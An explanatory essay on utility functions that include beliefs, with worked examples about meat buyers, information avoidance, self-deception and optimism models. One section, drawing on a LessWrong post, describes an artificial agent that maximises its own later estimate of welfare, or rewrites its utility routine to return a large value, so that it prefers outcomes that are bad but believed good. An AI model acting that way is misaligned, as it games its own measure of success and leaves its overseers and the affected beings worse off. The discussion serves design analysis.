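# Utility functions that depend on beliefs: valuing animal welfare as it is believed to be

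## What does it mean to put a belief inside a utility function?

Economists and decision theorists describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible result of her choices, with higher numbers for results she prefers. The function's inputs are called its arguments. In a simple model of a household, these might be the food it eats and its hours of leisure. Most utility functions take only facts about the world as arguments. Some also take one of the person's own beliefs, so her utility changes when she changes her mind, even if nothing else does.

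Models of people who care about animals use both kinds. A person's utility can depend on how the animals fare or on how she believes they fare. The two versions look much alike in a single purchase, but they can lead to different choices once she can influence what she will believe.

People rarely know for certain what their choices will bring about, so expected utility theory combines a utility function with credences. A person's credence in a claim is the probability she gives it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by her credence that the act will lead to it. The theory's slogan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is "choose the act with the highest expected utility". A person's expectation, or estimate, of a quantity such as next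 month's rainfall is likewise the average of its possible values, weighted by her credence in each.

In *Thoughts and Players*, an introduction to how economists think about beliefs, Molnar and Loewenstein (2022) count both credences and expectations as beliefs. They add that a belief, unlike a taste, can be compared with the true probability and found to be wrong.

### A shopper with two possible utility functions

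Take a shopper who likes meat and dislikes the suffering of animals. Let c be the amount of meat she buys and p its price per unit. U(c) is her enjoyment of the meat, measured in the same units as money; it rises with c, but each further unit adds less than the one before. Let w stand for the strength of her concern for animals, and X for the suffering that one unit of meat really causes. One way to write her utility is

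U(c) − pc − wXc

According to this formula, she cares about her enjoyment, her money and the suffering itself. If the animals suffer more than anyone ever discovers, her utility is lower, although she never feels the difference. This is outcome-based utility, because its arguments are facts about the world, whether or not she knows them.

Now let x be her estimate of X, and write

U(c) − pc − wxc

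Here she cares about her enjoyment, her money and the amount of suffering she believes she causes. The true figure appears nowhere. X could double and her utility would stay where it was, as long as her estimate did not move. This is belief-based utility, because one of her own beliefs is an argument of the function. Apart from the lettering, it is the utility function that Hestermann, Le Yaouanq and Treich (2020), in *An economic model of the meat paradox*, give their consumer. (The meat paradox is the fact that many people care about animals and also eat meat.)

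Here w is a taste, so no evidence could show it to be mistaken, but x is a belief and can be too high or too low. Two shoppers who buy different amounts of meat may differ in how much they care, or only in what they think happens on farms.

The two formulas lead to the same purchase in an example with invented numbers. Suppose that U(c) = 10c − c²/2 for amounts up to 10, the price p is 2 and w is 1. The shopper thinks X is equally likely to be 2 or 6, so her estimate x is 4. With outcome-based utility, she cannot calculate wXc because she does not know X, so she maximises the expected value of the whole expression. Since X appears only as a multiplier, it can be replaced by its average, which gives U(c) − pc − 4c. With belief-based utility, she maximises that same expression from the start. Either way, she buys meat up to the point where the enjoyment from an extra unit, 10 − c, equals the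 price of 2 plus 4 for her concern for animals, which is at four units.

Someone watching a shopper buy meat could not tell which utility function she has. The difference is in how well the purchase meets her own standard, which depends on both what is true and what she believes.

| True suffering per unit (X) | Her estimate after buying (x) | Outcome-based utility | Belief-based utility |
|---|---|---|---|
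| 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 0 |

In the first two rows her estimate stays at 4, so her belief-based utility is 8 in both, while her outcome-based utility is either 16 or 0, depending on the facts. In the third row she has read a false, reassuring label after coming home. The animals suffered as much as in the second row, but her belief-based utility has doubled. The last row shows the opposite error, a false report of cruelty on a farm that treats its animals comparatively well.

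The table also shows that the formula leaves the date of the estimate open. When she chooses, she has a present estimate of what will happen, and after acting she will have a later estimate of what happened. Hestermann and colleagues use one number for both. Their consumer forms a perception of the harm, decides how much meat to buy based on it, and afterwards feels guilt that depends on the same perception. The formula needs only one letter for the two estimates as long as they are equal.

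### Beliefs over utility and utility over beliefs

Both versions of the shopper involve beliefs, but only one puts them inside the utility function. Rabin (2018), in the lecture slides *Belief-Based Utility*, describes ordinary expected utility as "beliefs over utility, not utility over beliefs". He writes the usual function as U(c), where c stands for physical or experienced outcomes, and the belief-based one as U(c, p), where p is a current or recent belief about something. Here p is already the price of meat, so b will stand for the belief and the function will be U(c, b).

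In ordinary expected utility, the belief stays outside the utility function. If b is the shopper's credence that the animals suffered badly, her expected utility is b times the utility of the bad case plus (1 − b) times the utility of the better one. The credence determines how much weight each case gets in her decision, but not how good or bad either case is. In U(c, b), the belief is an argument of the function, along with the meat, c, and describes a state of mind that she likes or dislikes being in.

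Rabin gives several examples about food. Whether the food someone has just eaten is poisonous will matter a good deal to her later, but believing it is poisonous makes her miserable now, even if the food is safe. Someone who thinks her meal is fattening may feel guilty about it. Rabin's last food example is close to the shopper's case. A person is happier if she thinks her food was produced without exploitation.

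Watching a person may not reveal which utility function she has. Rabin gives the case of Henrik, a maker of widgets, whose utility is his wage, minus his effort, plus some multiple of his credence that he is good at the job. Whether that multiple is positive, zero or negative, Henrik seeks information about his talent only when it would help him decide what to do. If he revises his credences correctly, his possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, average out to his present one. The pleasure he can expect from good news therefore cancels the pain he can expect from bad news. This holds because his utility is linear in his credence, so each extra point of credence adds the same amount. Rabin concludes that linear belief-based preferences can matter a lot for a person's well-being without affecting her behaviour.

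For a fixed amount of meat, the shopper's guilt also changes linearly with her estimate. Her purchases may therefore be poor evidence of which formula is right, and a modeller who prefers one needs another reason for doing so.

### The estimate as a guide and as the thing valued

The shopper's estimate of X can play two roles. She may care about X itself and, because she cannot see it, use the estimate to decide how much meat to buy. Or the estimate itself may make her better or worse off. Similarly, a driver looks at the fuel gauge because she cares how much fuel is in the tank, but someone who cared only about the position of the needle would look at it just as often.

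A little more notation separates the roles. Write c*(x) for the amount of meat the shopper buys when her estimate is x. With belief-based utility, she ends up with

U(c*(x)) − p·c*(x) − w·x·c*(x)

and with outcome-based utility, when the true figure is X, she ends up with

U(c*(x)) − p·c*(x) − w·X·c*(x)

The estimate appears inside c*(x) in both lines as a stand-in, because in both cases she has to decide based on what she thinks. Only the belief-based line also includes it in the last term, where it determines how much guilt to subtract. Hestermann and colleagues compare the same two expressions, with the expected harm after bad news in place of X, and note that a consumer with the outcome-based one would have no reason to deceive herself.

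A utility function can also include both X and x, with a weight on each. A person may want animals to fare well and, separately, want not to have to think that they don't. The formulas that include only X or only x are the ends of a range, and real shoppers could fall anywhere along it.

### Why a modeller might choose the belief

A model that assumed the shopper knew X would be a poor one, because nobody observes X directly. The shopper sees a packet, and even a farmer has to infer how an animal feels from its behaviour and injuries. Hestermann and colleagues let X cover everything the consumer is unsure of: the conditions in which farmers keep the animals, how much pain and pleasure the animals can feel, and even how necessary meat is for good health. A visit to the farm would not settle whether the animals are sentient, meaning able to have such feelings at all.

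These are good reasons for giving her an estimate, but only as a stand-in for the true value. Expected utility theory handles facts that people do not know without assuming that they care about the belief itself. The step from one role to the other is easy to miss when Hestermann and colleagues introduce x, because they explain that the consumer is uncertain about X and therefore evaluates the harm by her expectation of it. A consumer with outcome-based utility would do the same. Their model is belief-based because of a separate assumption, that people care about their perception of X and are indifferent to its true value. They call this the core of the model and defend it with experiments on how people handle information in moral dilemmas, which makes it a psychological claim that evidence can count for or against.

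Guilt gives the belief-based formula better support, because it depends on what a person believes. A shopper who thinks her chicken lived well feels no guilt even if it lived badly, and one who wrongly suspects cruelty feels guilty anyway. If the last term of the formula measures guilt, it should therefore contain x rather than X. But the modeller still has to decide whether the term should measure guilt. The shopper may feel guilty because she cares about the suffering, and in that case a modeller who includes only the guilt leaves out the concern that causes it. Ordinary descriptions do not settle which formula to use. Treich (2025), in *An Economic Model of the Meat Paradox*, a later chapter on the same problem, describes consumers who experience "disutility from harming animals", which fits either formula.

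Some economists reach the belief-based view differently, starting from the idea that economics deals only with human benefit. In the lecture *Animal welfare*, McInerney (2002) told animal scientists that animal welfare is "in reality a subset of human welfare". His argument combines two claims. The first is that animals' wellbeing counts in economics only so far as it matters to people, and the second is that people respond to their perceptions of that wellbeing because doing so makes them feel better. Only the second leads to belief-based utility. An economist can hold that only human preferences count and still find that many people want the animals themselves to suffer less, whether or not those people ever hear of it.

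### Beliefs in the history of economics

Early writers on utility would have found the belief-based formula natural. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility was widely taken to be a psychological quantity until the early twentieth century, often pleasure and the absence of pain, and what people believe plainly affects how much pleasure they feel. Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, counted among the simple pleasures those of benevolence, which come from pleasures "supposed to be possessed" by other beings, including animals; the matching pains come from pains "supposed to be endured". Molnar and Loewenstein, who favour a return to this older view, date the break with it to the middle of the twentieth century. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, credences serve only as weights in a decision. In George Stigler's 1961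 work on the economics of information, information is valuable only for the better decisions it allows. Molnar and Loewenstein attribute the change partly to convenience, since food and housing have prices and are fairly easy to measure, while it is far from obvious what a belief costs. The older view began to recover around 1980. David Kreps and Evan Porteus modelled people who care when they learn an uncertain outcome, apart from any use they can make of the information. George Akerlof and William Dickens showed that well-informed workers in a dangerous industry might choose to believe it is safer than it is, and so skip precautions. Thomas Schelling, in an essay on the mind as a consuming organ, observed that people also consume by thinking. By 2020 there were enough separate models for Dillenberger and Raymond (2020), in *Additive-Belief-Based Preferences*, to propose a general class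 that includes many of them. Rabin told his students in 2018 that he thought most preferences were belief-based, and admitted that few behavioural economists shared his obsession with them.

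## When does valuing the belief change what an agent chooses?

The shopper with outcome-based utility and the shopper with belief-based utility both bought four units of meat because suffering entered the formula in proportion to X and nothing either shopper did could change her estimate of X.

Without proportionality, the two shoppers can choose differently even if their beliefs stay fixed. Suppose severe suffering counts more than proportionally, so the last term of the formula is X²c/4 instead of Xc, and X is still equally likely to be 2 or 6. The average of X² is 20, so the outcome-based shopper counts each unit as 5 worth of harm and buys three. If the belief-based shopper's guilt depends only on her average estimate of 4, she counts each unit as 4²/4 = 4 worth of harm and buys four. They differ because a single average leaves out the risk of the worst case. A modeller could remove the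 difference by letting guilt depend on all her credences, so it has little to do with whether she cares about animals or about beliefs.

The difference matters more when an action also changes the belief. Suppose the shopper has read a convincing report that X is 6, but she could make herself believe, without effort or expense, that it is 2. She would buy two units if her estimate were 6 and six if it were 2. Changing her estimate to 2 would raise her belief-based utility from 2 to 18, but lower her outcome-based utility from 2 to −6, because each of the six units of meat would still cause 6 units of suffering. A shopper who values the belief would therefore choose to change her estimate, while one who values the outcome would refuse.

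### Present and later estimates

*Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* (JGWeissman, 2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same split in the design of an artificial agent. A programmer has a utility function over states of the universe and gives the agent a routine, CalculateUtility, that works out the function's value from what the agent currently knows. The agent could pick the action after which it expects the routine to return the highest number. Or it could apply the routine now to the results it expects from each action, and pick the action whose results score highest.

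Let W be the true welfare of a flock of hens and ŵ the agent's later estimate of it. A later-estimate agent chooses the act a that maximises E[ŵ | a], while a present-estimate agent chooses the act that maximises E[W | a]. In both cases, E is the average weighted by the agent's credences at the moment of choice.

The two agents disagree when one of the options involves a false belief. For example, option A might leave the hens with a welfare of 2 and the agent believing it is 10, while option B gives them a welfare of 6, which the agent correctly believes. The later-estimate agent compares 10 with 6 and chooses A, while the present-estimate agent compares 2 with 6 and chooses B, which is better for the hens.

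JGWeissman explains in a footnote that a programmer might expect the later-estimate design to work because she has also built the agent to hold accurate beliefs. As long as the agent's later estimates are right, a high estimate means high welfare. In another footnote, JGWeissman describes a similar fault in an agent that can rewrite CalculateUtility itself to return a large value whatever the state of the universe.

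The post's advice to maximise expected utility, not the expected perception of it, is for those who care about states of the universe. An agent whose utility really is belief-based makes no error by its own standard when it takes A. It makes the same choices as an agent that was meant to have outcome-based utility but has a design fault. An agent can also care about both true welfare and its later estimate of welfare. If it gives them weights of α and 1 − α, A scores 10 − 8α and B scores 6, so it switches to B once α is above one half.

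In the discussion below *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, one commenter objected that a rational agent could never detect an option like A, because it would have to infer both that A leads to a welfare of 2 and that A leads to a welfare of 10. The reply was that the agent instead needs to infer that A leads to 2 and that it will later believe A led to 10. A further comment applied the objection to simple logical programs, in which storing a statement is the same as believing it. How could such a program infer that it would believe something without already believing it? The reply was that an agent can know what another agent believes without sharing the belief, and it can treat its future self as another agent.

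People can do this too. A woman can write the wrong time for a meeting in her diary and predict that on Thursday she will believe it, though she doesn't believe it now. She can predict this only because she knows she will have forgotten the trick by then.

### The dog and the two buttons

A person can press one of two buttons. The first will make a dog sad but leave her believing that it is happy. The second will make the dog happy but leave her believing that it is sad. If she cares about the dog, she will press the second button, which seems to show that she values the dog's happiness more than believing that it is happy.

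A sceptic can reply that she has not shown this, because she has no access to the dog's future happiness, only to what she thinks it will be. She has compared two of her present beliefs, one about how the dog will feel and one about what she will later think, and has given priority to the first. According to the sceptic, she is optimising her picture of the world whatever she chooses.

This accurately describes how she decides, since her present estimate is a belief like any other, but it doesn't make her utility belief-based. She cannot raise her present estimate of the dog's happiness by planning to be deceived, because she knows about the plan. When she considers pressing the misleading button, she expects the dog to be sad. To get a high present estimate, she has to find an act she thinks will make the dog happy, so the estimate guides her as the fuel gauge guides a driver who wants fuel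 in the tank.

The sceptic's argument also confuses where a calculation takes place with what it is about. A person makes decisions using thoughts in her mind, but those thoughts can be about things outside it. For each possible future, she can predict her own mood or the number of healthy hens, and base her choice on either.

Whether she wants to read the labels may be better evidence of her motives than which button she presses after reading them. Pressing the kind button may give her immediate pleasure, because she likes to think of herself as someone who puts the dog first. But if she wanted only that pleasure, she would have a reason not to find out what the buttons do, since she could then press either one with a clear conscience.

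The line is harder to draw for people than for a program with a named routine. One commenter on JGWeissman's post pointed out that people can regard happiness either as utility itself or as a fallible detector of utility. The commenter thought that, on the detector view, most forms of entertainment give only counterfeit utility.

### The average of later beliefs

Anyone who updates her beliefs correctly can expect to move them only so far in a direction she likes. A Bayesian revises her credences by Bayes' rule, which shifts credence towards the possibilities that made the evidence more likely. Her credence before seeing the evidence is her prior, and her credence afterwards is her posterior. As in Rabin's example of the widget maker, the posteriors she might reach average out to her prior. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

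Let b be the agent's credence that the hens on a certain farm suffer. Her prior is 0.5, and a test would settle the question. She expects b to move to 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its average after the test is still 0.5. An unreliable test would move b less in either direction, but the average would be the same. If she expected a test to lower b on average, she would already have reason to lower it.

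If an agent remembers what it did and updates as a Bayesian, the martingale property implies that E[ŵ | a] equals E[W | a] for every act, so the later-estimate and present-estimate designs rank all acts alike. For example, after taking option A, such an agent would know it had taken A and would put the hens' welfare at 2.

However, only the average posterior is fixed. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that some source of information can produce any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior. In the paper's example, a judge believes there is a 0.3 chance that a defendant is guilty and will convict if her credence reaches 0.5. A prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the result honestly. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation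 works. When the result points to guilt, her credence rises to exactly 0.5 and she convicts, which happens 60% of the time although only 30% of defendants are guilty. When it points to innocence, her credence falls to 0, so her average credence is still 0.3.

A shopper could do the same to herself. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a farm treats its hens well, and she feels at ease buying its eggs once that chance reaches 0.5. A thorough audit would put her at ease 30% of the time. A lenient certification scheme with the same error rate as the prosecutor's investigation would put her at ease 60% of the time, even if she interpreted its results correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow note a strong connection between their problem and models of people who have preferences over their own beliefs and choose what information to obtain.

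### When information is worth avoiding

The kind of information the shopper wants depends on how her utility changes with her credence that the hens suffer. Suppose she cannot act on the test result, so it affects only how she feels. The three functions below all give her a utility of 0 when she is sure that the hens are fine and −10 when she is sure that they suffer, but they differ at the credences in between.

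| Utility from the belief | Expected utility with the test | Utility without the test | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10b | −5 | −5 | Indifferent |
| −10b² | −5 | −2.5 | Avoids the test |
| −10√b | −5 | about −7.1 | Seeks the test |

The test is worth −5 in every row because it always leaves her certain one way or the other. With −10b², a moderate suspicion hurts little compared with certainty, so starting from 0.5, bad news would lower her utility by 7.5 and good news would raise it by only 2.5. With −10√b, even a slight suspicion is unpleasant, so good news would raise her utility by about 7.1 and bad news would lower it by about 2.9.

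In *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) give the general rule for a question with two possible answers. A Bayesian avoids information if her utility is concave in her credence (the curve bends downwards, like −10b²) and seeks it if her utility is convex (the curve bends upwards). They compare the prior to a person's wealth before a fair bet and the posterior to her wealth after it. People whose utility is concave in wealth dislike fair bets.

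Some people will pay to stay uninformed. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) describes an experiment in which Ganguly and Tasoff offered participants tests for two types of herpes virus. Five per cent gave up $10 to avoid the result for type 1, and 16% did so for type 2, which most of them considered more serious. Concave utility is one possible explanation.

In this model, avoiding information can be a sign that someone cares about her beliefs, but it does not show which belief she wants. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that adding a term that is linear in the credence never changes which information a Bayesian chooses. For example, adding 20b to −10b² gives 20b − 10b², which rises with b, so a person with this utility function is happiest when she is sure that the hens suffer. Her utility is 7.5 without the test and 5 with it, so she avoids the test by the same margin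 of 2.5 as the person who dreads the news.

The model also rules out behaviour that seems common. Eliaz and Spiegler describe a patient who wants accurate medical tests when he is fairly sure he is healthy and avoids them when he is fairly sure he is ill. Similarly, a shopper might watch a film about a farm only when she expects to like what she sees. No utility function over posteriors can produce this pattern in a Bayesian.

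The proof is short when the question has only two answers. Since linear terms make no difference, one can set her utility to 0 at b = 0 and at b = 1, so that full information is always worth 0. Suppose that when b is close to 0 she prefers full information to any other source. One such source would usually leave her sure that the hens are fine and occasionally move her to some credence y. If full information is at least as good as that source, her utility at y cannot be above 0. Since y could be any credence, her utility is never above 0, so full information must be at least as good as every other source whatever her prior, including when she strongly suspects that the hens suffer.

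The hen test affects only how the shopper feels, but shoppers can often act on what they learn. Eliaz and Spiegler's results still apply, because a shopper's utility from each posterior can include what she gains by choosing the best action given that posterior. But being able to act changes the shape of that utility and can give her a reason to seek information. In standard economic theory, as Golman and colleagues explain, anyone can ignore free information without loss. The meat buyer from the earlier example gains from information even though her guilt is linear in her estimate. With an estimate of 4, she buys four units and has a utility of 8. If she learns the truth before shopping, she buys six units when X is 2, for a utility of 18, or two units when X is 6, for a utility of 2. Her average utility is then 10.

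Hestermann and colleagues prove this more generally. When consumers can adjust their purchases to their estimate, utility is a convex function of that estimate, so a consumer who accepts bad news wants to be informed. The outcome-based shopper gains the same 2 from learning the truth, so a shopper who wants to know could have either utility function.

Even an agent whose utility is linear and who updates correctly may avoid news, because news can make her think about a subject she would otherwise have ignored. If −10b counts at only half strength while she isn't thinking about the hens, ignorance is worth −2.5 and the test is worth −5, so she will avoid the test.

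### What planned self-deception requires

A Bayesian can choose her sources and avoid evidence, but this does not give her an option like A, where she arranges a welfare of 2 and expects to believe that it is 10. For A to be possible, her later self would have to forget what she did, misread the evidence or be unable to detect that someone had tampered with it.

Eliaz and Spiegler recommend that economists who put beliefs into utility functions also consider dropping the assumption of Bayesian updating. They illustrate this with a person who treats every source as conclusive, however unreliable. Suppose a "happy hens" label appears on all the farms where the hens are fine and on half of the farms where they suffer. A Bayesian whose credence b that the hens suffer starts at 0.5 lowers it to one third when she sees the label and raises it to 1 when she doesn't, so her average credence after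 looking is still 0.5. Someone who takes the label at face value moves to 0 with probability 0.75 and to 1 with probability 0.25. Her average credence after looking is 0.25, so even with the linear utility −10b she expects to gain 2.5 from looking for the label.

To exploit this on purpose, she would have to know now that the label is unreliable and fail to allow for it later. People who set a clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late have the same problem, because the trick stops working when they remember to subtract the ten minutes. The consumer in Hestermann and colleagues' model also faces this obstacle. She can hide bad news from her later self, but her later self knows how often she does so. If good and bad news were equally likely and she always hides the bad, her later self learns nothing from remembering only good news. Her estimate is then 4, which is more comfortable than the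 6 she was told but less comfortable than 2.

Some evidence suggests that people update their beliefs in the lopsided way that self-deception requires. Golman and colleagues report that Mobius and co-authors found that people changed their beliefs about their own ability more after good news than after bad. In an experiment by Peysakhovich and Karmarkar, participants said how much they would pay for a gamble on drawing a red ball from an urn, knowing only the minimum and maximum number of red balls in it. They offered more when they learned that the minimum was higher, but their offers didn't change when they learned that the maximum was lower. Someone who knew she reacted this way could expect mixed news to make her more optimistic on average.

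Desires can also affect what an agent pays attention to. In a 1967 experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, Brock and Balloun played speeches masked by static, which listeners could remove by pressing a button repeatedly. Smokers worked harder to clear a speech that denied a link between smoking and cancer than one that supported it. *Valence & Beliefs*, an essay on how the brain handles wishful thinking, argues that control over attention and movement provides loopholes through which desires can influence beliefs. This influence has limits, since, as the essay points out, people don't spend the day reopening their wallets expecting to find them full of cash.

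Beliefs can also drift predictably without any attempt at self-deception. According to *polarization is not standard bayesian*, the way people sort themselves into political camps implies that their beliefs often violate the martingale property. *Contra Kevin Dorst’s Rational Polarization* discusses a man who is undecided about two political claims and thinks there is a 50% chance that they are either both true or both false. He knows that he is about to form opinions and that almost everyone who does so accepts both claims or rejects both, so he can expect to become more confident that they are either both true or both false. Dorst argues that such a shift can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is rational to be unsure what to conclude from it, but the essay disputes this. If Dorst is right, a person could foresee a change in her own beliefs without planning to forget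 or misread anything, and the limit on expected beliefs would be looser than in the standard theory.

An agent that controls its own observations could feed itself false evidence, but if it remembered doing so, correct updating would lead it to discount that evidence. To deceive itself without reasoning badly, it would also have to erase its memory of the set-up and any other trace from which it could work out what it had done.

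## How do economists model people who care about their own beliefs?

A utility function can include a belief without determining what the person will believe. If the shopper could choose her estimate of animal suffering, she would set it at zero and eat as much meat as she liked. Economists therefore add an assumption about what constrains beliefs, and their models differ mainly in that assumption. The models also differ in which belief affects utility, from a worker's belief about his own safety to a guess about what someone else expects.

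### Cognitive dissonance

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with one's other beliefs or behaviour. People often relieve it by changing the belief. In Akerlof and Dickens's 1982 model of dangerous work, which Eliaz and Spiegler consider probably the first to put a belief into a utility function, a worker chooses whether to change his belief. His credence that he will have an accident affects his utility because it makes him afraid. As Brunnermeier and Parker summarise the model in *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the worker has accurate beliefs when he chooses an industry in the first period, but he knows that he will play down its hazards in the second. Playing them down can make him worse off because he acts on his beliefs.

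In an invented example, an accident would cost the worker 100 and has a true probability of 10%. Equipment that would prevent it will soon be available for 4. Until then, he suffers fear equivalent to a loss of 2 for each percentage point of probability he assigns to an accident. If he believes the true figure, he loses 20 to fear and spends 4 on the equipment, for a total of 24. If he believes the probability is 4%, the lowest at which the equipment still seems worth buying, he loses 8 to fear and spends 4, for a total of 12. If he believes the job is perfectly safe, he feels no fear and buys nothing, so his expected loss is 10. This is the best he can do by his own choice, but he would be better off if a law made the equipment compulsory. He could then ignore the danger without running any risk, and his total loss would fall from 10 to 4.

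The theory also has the odd implication that severe punishment may make some people more likely to commit a crime when an opportunity comes up. In Dickens's *Crime and Punishment Again*, people who face only mild punishment may have to find reasons for staying honest, and they end up underestimating what they could gain from crime. Severe punishment makes those reasons unnecessary.

### Anticipatory feelings

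*Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) models people whose utility depends on their beliefs about their own future, which produce hope or dread before the outcome is known. People in the model cannot choose these beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule.

Caplin and Leahy show that anticipation can cause time inconsistency, meaning that a person makes a plan and later prefers to abandon it although nothing unexpected has happened. Rabin, in *Belief-Based Utility*, illustrates this with a holiday that costs $10,000. Looking forward to it is worth $4,000 to the buyer, and the trip and the memories are worth $8,000. If she cannot get a refund, she buys the holiday and gains $2,000. If she can cancel up to the day before and lose only $50, she will prefer the refund of $9,950 to a trip worth $8,000, because by then she has already enjoyed the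 anticipation. She can foresee this, so she never looks forward to the trip and does not buy it. The right to cancel makes her worse off, which cannot happen to a single rational decision-maker in standard theory.

*From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory* (Caplin, 2011) uses a similar model to work out who wants a medical test. The disease is incurable and would begin in ten years, so the result affects only how the patient feels in the meantime. Let p be her credence that she is healthy. Her utility is αp + 1 − α if she is healthy and βp if she is ill, since hope makes her life better even then. If p starts at 0.5, a conclusive test raises her utility by α/2 if she is healthy and lowers it by β/2 if she is ill. These cases are equally likely, so she wants the test if α is greater than β. She has a preference about information even though her utility in each case is linear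 in p, because the value of hope depends on whether she is healthy.

Caplin also applies the approach to health warnings, drawing on the work of Kim Witte. Suppose fear equals the risk of a disease multiplied by the attention a person pays to it. A precaution lowers the risk but reminds her of the disease, which raises her attention by, say, half. If the precaution cuts the risk from 20% to 15%, her fear rises from 20 to 22.5, but if it cuts the risk to 5%, her fear falls to 7.5. A more alarming warning magnifies both changes, so it encourages people to take the effective precaution and discourages them from taking the weak one.

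### Optimal expectations

Brunnermeier and Parker also let beliefs depart from the evidence, but not through a conscious choice. In their model, a hard-wired process sets a person's beliefs once, to maximize her average well-being over her life. She does not know that this has happened, so she cannot work backwards to the true probabilities. From then on she updates by Bayes' rule. The belief that matters is about how well her future will go, and the process limits her optimism only because she will act on it. She also cannot believe in something impossible, so she can be sure of winning a lottery only if she has a ticket.

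In the simplest case, which Brunnermeier and Parker set out in their slides, she acts in the first period and consumes in the second. Leaving aside a constant for discounting, her well-being is

W = ½Ê[u] + ½E[u]

Here u is her utility from consumption, Ê is the average weighted by her own beliefs, and E is the average weighted by the true probabilities. The first term is what she feels while she waits, and the second is the utility she will get on average.

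Suppose she can invest any share of her savings in a company whose stock will either double in value or become worthless. The true probability that it doubles is 0.6. Her utility is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of her final wealth to her starting wealth, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and not investing gives her 0. If her credence q that the stock will double is at least one half, her best plan is to invest a share of 2q − 1.

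| Her credence (q) | Share invested | Anticipated utility | True expected utility | Average (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 8.2 | −0.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 19.3 | −8.5 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 36.8 | −29.1 | 3.8 |

When her credence q is 0.8 instead of 0.6, she gains 17.3 in feeling and loses 10.5 by investing too much. She invests so much that her true expected utility is lower than if she left her savings alone. Her average well-being is still higher than with accurate beliefs, and it peaks at about 5.5 when q is slightly above 0.8. Beyond that point, the further loss from overinvesting is larger than the further gain in feeling. If she were certain of success, she would invest everything and face a 40% chance of ruin.

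Some optimism benefits her because a small error does little harm. Raising q from 0.60 to 0.61 adds about 0.43 to her anticipated utility and lowers her true expected utility by only about 0.02, since the amount she invests is still close to the best one. Brunnermeier and Parker find that, in general, the gain from a small bias is roughly proportional to its size, while the loss grows with its square.

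The model predicts that people will buy lottery tickets and other long shots that lose money on average but let them dream of a large win. It also predicts that people with the same information will disagree. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, the good outcome for a traded asset has a true probability of 0.75. In equilibrium, 78% of traders believe it is 0.82 and hold the asset, while the other 22% believe it is 0.38 and bet against it. Beliefs should also be more accurate when mistakes do more harm, and Brunnermeier and Parker point to evidence that weather forecasters and people who set published gambling odds predict very well.

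### Memory and the later self

Another family of models explains how a person can come to hold a pleasant belief while knowing her own habits. Bénabou and Tirole (2016) survey these models in *Mindful Economics*, building on a model they published in 2002. They treat a person at different dates as separate selves. Self 0 receives good or bad news and can remember bad news accurately, reinterpret it or forget it. Self 1 forms a belief from what is left, acts on it and lives with the feelings it causes, until the truth comes out in the last period.

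The belief may concern her ability, her moral worth or her future. Self 0 may want to make it more favorable because that feels better, or because it will help Self 1 keep working, much as parents tell a child that homework is always rewarded. Either way, Self 1 may make worse decisions. Self 1 also knows that she tends to forget bad news, so she gives good news less weight. Suppose that good and bad news are equally likely and that Self 0 hides half of the bad news. Three quarters of the time, Self 1 remembers nothing bad, and her credence that the news was good is two thirds. The other quarter of the time, she remembers bad news, and her credence is zero. Her average credence is 0.5, the same as it would have been without hiding.

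Therefore, if her utility is linear in that credence and she fully allows for her habit, hiding news gives her no more pleasure on average, and the bad decisions still harm her. Self 0 may do it anyway, because once bad news has arrived, hiding it raises Self 1's credence from zero to two thirds. Bénabou and Tirole call such an outcome a self-trap. The habit can also sustain itself. Someone who often hides bad news distrusts her good news and acts on it cautiously, so hiding more is fairly safe, whereas denial is dangerous for someone who is honest with herself, because she acts boldly on good news. Hestermann and colleagues' model of the meat eater belongs to this family.

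Bénabou and Tirole report a memory experiment by Chew and co-authors that fits the prediction. Participants answered four questions from an intelligence test. Two months later they saw those questions with the answers, along with two new ones they had never answered, and earned money for correctly recalling how they had done. They were six times as likely to remember a wrong answer as right as they were to remember a right answer as wrong. For the new questions, 56% remembered giving a right answer and 9% a wrong one. Some of this may be hindsight, since an answer can look obvious once people have read it.

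### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

In a psychological game, a player's payoff depends on beliefs as well as on what everyone does. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced these games in 1989, and Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg later used them to model guilt. In their model, a player feels guilty when he gives another player less than she expected.

Suppose Ann can either end a game at once, so that she and Ben get 5 each, or trust Ben. If she trusts him, he can share, so that both get 10, or keep 14 and leave her with nothing. Let t be Ann's credence that he will share. If she trusts him, she expects 10t, and if he then keeps the money, he disappoints her by that amount. Ben cannot observe t, so he uses his estimate of it, e. If he feels one point of guilt for each point of disappointment he expects to cause, sharing is worth 10 to him and keeping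 is worth 14 − 10e. With the same money at stake, he keeps it when e is 0.2, because keeping is worth 12, but shares when e is 0.8, because keeping is then worth only 6.

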